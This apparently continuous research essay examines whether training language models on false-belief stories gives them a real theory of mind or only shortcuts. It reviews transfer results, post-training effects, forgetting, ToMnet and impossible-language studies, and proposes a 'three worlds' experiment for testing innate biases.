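| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| One | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Four | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| One, two and three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

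Training the model on questions with four levels of belief (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks) made it much worse at questions with one level (what Dan thinks). Anyone who can answer the first kind should be able to answer the second, so a revised theory would be unlikely to cause this drop. It is what we would expect if the model had instead learned a rule that works best for long chains of names.

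The last row shows how misleading a transfer ratio can be when the untrained questions have the same shortcut as the trained ones. The average gain was 31.4 points on the three trained levels and 60.0 on the untrained fourth level, a ratio of 1.9. Fourth-level questions on Hi-ToM are among the easiest to answer by a rule, even though they look like a demanding test of generalisation.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that at least the small models used shortcuts. After training, the 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Ella leaves while a tomato is in a red envelope, and other people then move it to a bathtub, a bucket and finally back to the envelope. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. For its reasoning, the 0.5B model copied the words "reasoning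 process here" from its instructions. It then correctly answered "red envelope", which a model could also have done by just naming the tomato's real location.

The 7B model for long texts wrote more useful reasoning, describing who had left and when. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on four-level questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still reached 77.3% without the reasoning's concluding sentence. The 7B model had evidently learned to pick out relevant events. The 0.5B model's reasoning does not show this ability, but applying the rule also requires those events.

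### Training on stories without an easy rule

To see whether better data would help, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM and then tested it on ExploreToM and on ToMATO, a set of conversations. They compared reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons before answering, with supervised training, in which it learns to reproduce the correct answer directly:

| Trained on | Method | Tested on | Gain on trained set | Gain on untrained set | Transfer ratio |
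|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Reinforcement | Hi-ToM | 32.3 | −8.3 | −0.26 |
| OpenToM | Reinforcement | ExploreToM | 42.7 | 9.0 | 0.21 |
| OpenToM | Reinforcement | ToMATO | 42.7 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| OpenToM | Supervised | ExploreToM | 36.7 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| OpenToM | Supervised | ToMATO | 36.7 | −10.7 | −0.29 |

The first row matches the ratio from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM in Sarangi and Salam's experiment, although the two teams used different training algorithms. With OpenToM and reinforcement learning, both ratios are positive. The transfer is still modest, and the larger gain is on ExploreToM, which also has shortcuts. There was also no comparison with training on unrelated questions, so some of the gain might come from practice at reasoning about stories in general.

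Zhong and colleagues also changed a few words in test stories so that the right answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the supervised model's fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. These scores allow a simple calculation. If a model gets 89.1% of the originals and 81.2% of the altered stories right, it must get both versions right in at least

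89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3%

of pairs. For the supervised model the minimum is only 49.1%. So the first model was using the altered words in most of the stories, as it should if it understands that a person's likes affect how they react. The researchers tested on altered stories but did not train on them. Training on one kind of alteration, such as a change in what somebody likes, and testing on another, such as a change in what they can see, would be a stronger test of whether the model had learned a general principle.

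One could also train a model to state the principle. Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, had models write an if-then rule before each answer. For a story about oat milk, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Theory-theorists describe this kind of link between belief and action, though this rule is about Noor rather than people in general.

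Asking Qwen2.5 models for a rule, without further training, raised their average accuracy by 6.9 points, so they already had some relevant knowledge that they weren't using. After reinforcement learning, models that wrote rules averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely. Models trained to imitate another model's rules did worse than models trained only on the answers.

The reward program checked only that the rule contained the word "if" and that the answer was right, so a model could earn full marks with an empty rule. In the 7B model, writing rules added about 11 points on both Hi-ToM and ToMi, which have shortcuts, compared with 4.6 points on OpenToM. The if-then format may just be a convenient way to write down a shortcut. Oh and colleagues tested only on new questions from the sets they had trained on, so their results don't give a transfer ratio. However, they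 found that rules from models with at least 3 billion weights usually helped GPT-4o-mini, while rules from smaller models made it worse.

### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards in OLMo 2

Developers don't normally train their models on false-belief tests. The ordinary post-training of OLMo 2 is a useful comparison because it is meant to make answers helpful and correct in general. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the models after each stage of this training on the 192 stories about moved objects.

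Smaller models did somewhat better on false beliefs after post-training, mainly because of the training on demonstrations and preferences. The 32B model changed least, but it already answered most of these stories correctly. Post-training usually made little difference on true beliefs. The main exception was the 32B model, which got considerably worse. The 1B model also got worse on true-belief stories that end with "goes to get".

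Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model improved a lot on false-belief stories without the word "thinks". When the word was included, its scores barely changed, so it still tended to treat people as mistaken when they had seen everything.

The results for 13B and 32B suggest different kinds of change. The 13B model got better at false beliefs after "goes to get" without a matching loss on true beliefs, so it seems to have made better use of what the character saw. The 32B model seems to have shifted towards expecting characters to be mistaken by default, which would lower its true-belief scores and could add little to false-belief scores that were already high. Neither change looks like a revised theory, because a model that had learned that seeing determines belief should also have become harder to mislead with the word "thinks".

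Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and found that instruction training made the wording matter less, but training for reasoning made it matter more. Reasoning versions did especially badly on false-belief tasks worded without "thinks". Only two of the model families tested, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, had reasoning versions. The test also gave those models no chance to reason before answering, so their answers may differ when they can.

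### Which things have minds

Post-training can also change which things a model says have minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied three small open-weight models, one from the Llama 3 family and two from Gemma 2. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much various things have mental qualities such as consciousness or intentions.

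Kim and colleagues estimate that safety training, which discourages chatbots from claiming to be conscious, lowers ratings by 2.3 points for chatbots and 1.6 points for animals. This leaves the animal ratings below the average from 500 people in the United States. The estimated effect on ratings for humans was 0.7 points and only borderline significant. Scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly, though a model can do well on one of them, Hi-ToM, without tracking beliefs.

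Deciding whether a dog or a chatbot has beliefs is a different task from working out what follows if it does. Scholl and Leslie could say that the module stays the same and the model now applies it to fewer things. A theory-theorist could reply that "animals have minds" is one claim in a larger theory, and evidence can change it without changing the rest. The ratings also moved gradually, whereas a parameter with two settings should switch from one to the other.

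A questionnaire may not reveal much about how a model makes predictions, either. A model that has learned to deny that robots have beliefs might still predict that a robot will search where it last detected an object. Researchers could put a dog or a robot in Ed's place in the story about the keys and compare the models' predictions with their ratings.

### Suppressed answers and lost knowledge

If a model stops giving an answer after further training, it may still have the knowledge behind that answer. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), using small transformers and an artificial grammar with several ways of expressing the same thing. After pretraining the models, they trained them further on text without some of these expressions, removing half of them in the main experiment.

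The models soon produced almost none of the removed expressions, but they still understood them. When the researchers put a removed expression into the text, a model's internal activations and its predictions of what came next were almost the same as with an equivalent expression. This understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they had pretrained on two languages and then trained further on only one.

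They explain the two speeds by different kinds of movement in the weights. Suppose each training step changes the weights by an amount *η*, the learning rate. Steps that all push in the same direction add up, while random steps partly cancel out, so after *t* steps:

distance in a steady direction ≈ *η* × *t*

distance by random drift ≈ *η* × √*t*

The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for a steady push and 1/*η*² for random drift. Halving the learning rate makes suppression take twice as long and real forgetting four times as long, which fits the researchers' measurements.

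This may help explain why, in Lu and colleagues' study, supervised training on the belief questions pushed the models' maths scores close to zero, while reinforcement learning on the same questions hardly changed them. The supervised models had practised giving answers without working, so they may have stopped writing out calculations they could still do. If so, a little practice at writing out their working should bring the scores back quickly.

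Suppose a model used to expect people to look for things where they really are, and further training has taught it to predict from what people saw. The model may have replaced the old expectation or only learned not to act on it, and its answers could look the same in both cases. Amsterlaw and Wellman's work suggests that old and new ideas may coexist in children too. To test whether the model still has the old expectation, researchers could briefly train it on stories that favour that expectation, and give the same training to a model that never had it. If the first model adopted the old answers much faster, that would suggest the expectation had survived.

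## Training a learner in a world with a different psychology

Gopnik's chapter *Theories and modules* (1996) introduced the idea of testing whether a learner could acquire a different psychology. As Scholl and Leslie describe the experiment, a child would grow up among people with a radically different theory of mind. Theory-theory predicts that the child would learn that theory as easily as other children learn ours, while a strong modular account predicts that the child would end up with ours anyway. Scholl and Leslie agree that the experiment would be informative, but their hunch about the result is the opposite of Gopnik's.

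The people around this child might have strange ideas about minds but behave as we do, or their minds might really work by different rules. In the first case, a child who ended up with our theory might just have paid more attention to what people did than to what they said. The second case is the better test because the child's evidence would support the unfamiliar psychology.

Theory-theory also may not predict that children would learn a different psychology "as easily" as ours. Gopnik thinks children start with an initial theory and look for the simplest causal structure that fits the evidence, so they could take longer to learn a complicated psychology even if no module slowed them down. A child who never learned it, despite plenty of evidence, would be a bigger problem for theory-theory.

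Nobody can raise a child this way, but researchers can choose everything that a neural network learns from.

### Artificial agents on a grid

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. ToMnet was given a few of an agent's past episodes and then predicted its behaviour in a new grid. One part of the network summarised the agent's past behaviour, another the current episode, and a third made the prediction. The researchers built in this division, but ToMnet had to learn the agents' goals and what they could see.

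The researchers varied the agents from one experiment to the next:

- Some moved at random, each with its own fixed habits.
- Some preferred one of four objects, and in one experiment a fifth of them found moving so costly that they usually took the nearest object.
- Some were neural networks themselves. They were either blind, able to see nearby squares but without memory, or able to see and remember.

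The random agents come closest to Gopnik's experiment. In one population, each agent nearly always made the same move, while in another, agents varied their moves more. A ToMnet trained on one population predicted new agents from that population better than agents from the other. A ToMnet trained on both learned to expect either kind. So a ToMnet's expectations came from the agents it had observed.

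Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally and Anne task. An agent had to reach a star before fetching its favourite object. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places, and the agent could see the swap only if it happened within two squares of it. ToMnet's input included the whole grid. When the swap was out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head back to where it had last seen the object. But ToMnet didn't learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect them.

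Most surprisingly, ToMnet made the same kind of predictions even when no objects had swapped places during its training. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes the success of a similar network, ToMnet-N, mainly to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original ToMnet's success, because it did not need such scenarios. But ToMnet might have learned to predict that an agent would continue on its earlier course, and to mostly ignore distant changes, which would not require a concept of belief.

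None of these agents acted on what another agent had seen. To get closer to Gopnik's experiment, researchers could put two agents in each grid and give each agent the other's view instead of its own.

### Impossible languages

Linguists have already done a similar experiment with grammar. Chomsky and others claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as languages humans can learn. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering a collection of English text. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence or reversed part of it. In another, they put a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, so that the learner had to count. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting weights. The models learned English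 more efficiently than the impossible languages.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, added eight languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and some other alterations. They used 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language and kept every altered sentence the same length as the original. In most cases GPT-2 learned the original and altered versions equally easily, and sometimes it learned the altered, "impossible" version more easily.

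In another experiment with GPT-2, reported in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), the model learned natural language better than two impossible versions of it. Its average penalty per token ended at 0.83 on ordinary text, compared with 1.63 and 1.81 on the impossible versions. But the researchers trained only one model on each version, so they can't tell how much the result would vary between runs.

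*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages models have difficulty learning are simply more complex, or random. This serious objection would also apply to an unfamiliar psychology. A learner might be slow to pick up a strange rule about minds only because the rule takes an extra step to apply.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have altered a training corpus to change what a model learns about mental states. The 41 models that Trott and colleagues compared, for instance, all learned from ordinary text, in which people mostly act on what they have seen or heard.

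### Three worlds

One way to do it would be to write three sets of stories that differ only in what characters act on. Suppose that Ana and her brother Ben both see a key in a drawer. Carl then moves it to a jar, and Ana, Ben, both or neither may see him do it. Later Ana needs the key. The table shows where she looks:

| Who saw the move | World 1: people act on what they saw | World 2: people act on what is true | World 3: people act on what their relatives saw |
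|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Jar | Jar | Jar |
| Only Ana | Jar | Jar | Drawer |
| Only Ben | Drawer | Jar | Jar |
| Neither | Drawer | Jar | Drawer |

In World 3, Ana's own observation makes no difference to where she looks, so telepathy alone can't explain her behavior. If Ben could send her his thoughts, she would look in the jar when only he saw the move, but she would also look there when only she saw it.

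Chandra and colleagues' programming languages show how much the worlds differ. Memo-junior, their version of a 3-year-old's theory, can describe World 2, and the full language, memo, can describe World 1. World 3 would probably need a new language, since it breaks the link between what people observe and what they do.

### Making the stories match

A computer program could generate the stories from lists of names, objects and places. Prakash and colleagues made their stories about drinks this way, with 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states such as "coffee". They could change each of these separately and choose who saw what. An existing set of stories was less suitable because changing one event could make the rest senseless, as when a gate stays closed but the flood it should have released happens anyway.

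The same stories would appear in all three worlds, with only the last word different. If every place name is a single token, each story would also have the same length in all three. To balance word frequency, the program would write a second version of each story with the drawer and the jar swapped. Whichever rule applies, if one version ends in "drawer", the other ends in "jar", so each word ends half the stories about that pair of places in every world.

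In World 2 the answer is always the place the key was moved to, so a network could succeed by naming the last place mentioned. Adding a neutral sentence near the end that mentions the drawer in half of the stories and the jar in the other half would prevent this. The first version should also leave out the word "thinks", because Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it alone changes models' answers.

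The rest of the training text has to be about things like plants and weather, since ordinary writing about people would teach World 1's psychology. For the same reason, the network should start from random weights, and a language model shouldn't write the stories.

These controls don't make the three rules equally complex. World 2 requires only the key's location, World 1 also requires what Ana saw, and World 3 requires finding out who her brother is and what he saw. A matching set of stories about cameras would help. Each camera has a partner, and its screen shows what it recorded itself, what is really there, or what its partner recorded. Researchers could then count the stories a network needs before it gets 90% of new ones right, and calculate:

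extra cost for minds = (World 3 − World 1, people) − (World 3 − World 1, cameras)

Suppose a network needs 20,000 stories to learn World 1 and 30,000 to learn World 3 when the stories are about people, and 21,000 and 31,000 when they are about cameras. World 3 takes 10,000 more stories than World 1 in both cases, so it is harder only because its rule is more complex. If the network instead needed 50,000 stories about people to learn World 3, the gap would be 30,000 for people and still 10,000 for cameras. That difference of 20,000 stories would suggest a bias specific to minds.

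The network also has to be large enough and see enough stories, since Rivière and colleagues found that success on false-belief tests depends on both model size and the amount of training. Training on stories that all illustrate one rule should take far less text than ordinary pretraining, but researchers would first have to check that the network can learn World 1 and all the camera rules. They should also train several networks for each world and decide in advance how small a difference they will treat as no difference.

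### Tests on new stories

Testing a network on stories with new names and places would show whether it had memorised particular stories. A harder test is to leave out of training every story in which only the relative saw the move, then test the network on those stories. In World 1, the remaining stories fit the intended rule, but they also fit a rule that Ana looks in the jar if *either* she or the relative saw the move. In World 3, they fit the intended rule, but also a rule that she looks there only if *both* saw it. The network's answers to the omitted stories would show which rule it had learned.

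Another test would use misleading containers. All the training stories about people would involve moved objects, while the other training text would mention that sweet tubes contain sweets. In the test, Ana looks into a tube and finds pencils, but Ben never looks. If Ana wants a pencil, she should open the tube in World 1 but not in World 3. A network that gets this right in both worlds has learned something more general than where people look for moved objects.

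Finally, researchers could take networks from early and late in training and move them to a different world. The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Learning from random weights | Moving to another world |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed module, built in | Learns World 1 most easily, and makes World 1 mistakes in the others | Keeps making World 1 predictions |
| Parameterised module, built in | Learns only the worlds on its list of options, perhaps 1 and 2 | Switches between those options |
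| Acquired module | Learns all three | Easy early in training and hard later, while camera rules stay easy to change |
| Revisable theory | Learns all three, with simpler rules first, and applies them to containers | Follows the new evidence |
| Unrelated shortcuts | Does well on familiar kinds of story in all three but fails with containers | Has to relearn each kind of story |

A standard network has no innate module, so the first two rows mainly show what a built-in constraint would look like. The experiment could still reveal a weaker bias in the architecture.

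### What a network could show about children

If networks learned all three worlds equally easily after the correction for complexity, that would be good evidence that nothing built into them favours human psychology. It would not show that the same is true of children, whose brains have an evolutionary history that the networks do not share. Similarly, a robot might learn to walk by trial and error, but a foal can still be born with most of what it needs to walk within hours.

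Ziv and colleagues reason similarly about grammar. They think humans have innate biases that rule out certain languages, and they take GPT-2's success with those languages as evidence that it lacks these biases. A theory-theorist could accept that result and say that children lack the biases too.

The result would still bear on one argument for innateness. Scholl and Leslie doubt that children learn the concept of belief from their parents, partly because nobody can point to a belief and name it. If a network learned World 1 from stories without the word "thinks" and then passed the tests with new kinds of story, a general learner can learn how seeing connects to acting without anyone pointing to a belief. But if the network needed many thousands of stories, a child might still need an innate head start to learn this from far less.

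We would learn more about children if a network learned World 1 more easily than World 3, even after the comparison with cameras. The network would have a human-like preference without any mechanism that evolved for understanding minds. Children might then have the same preference for equally general reasons, so the fact that they all arrive at much the same psychology would be weaker evidence for a module.
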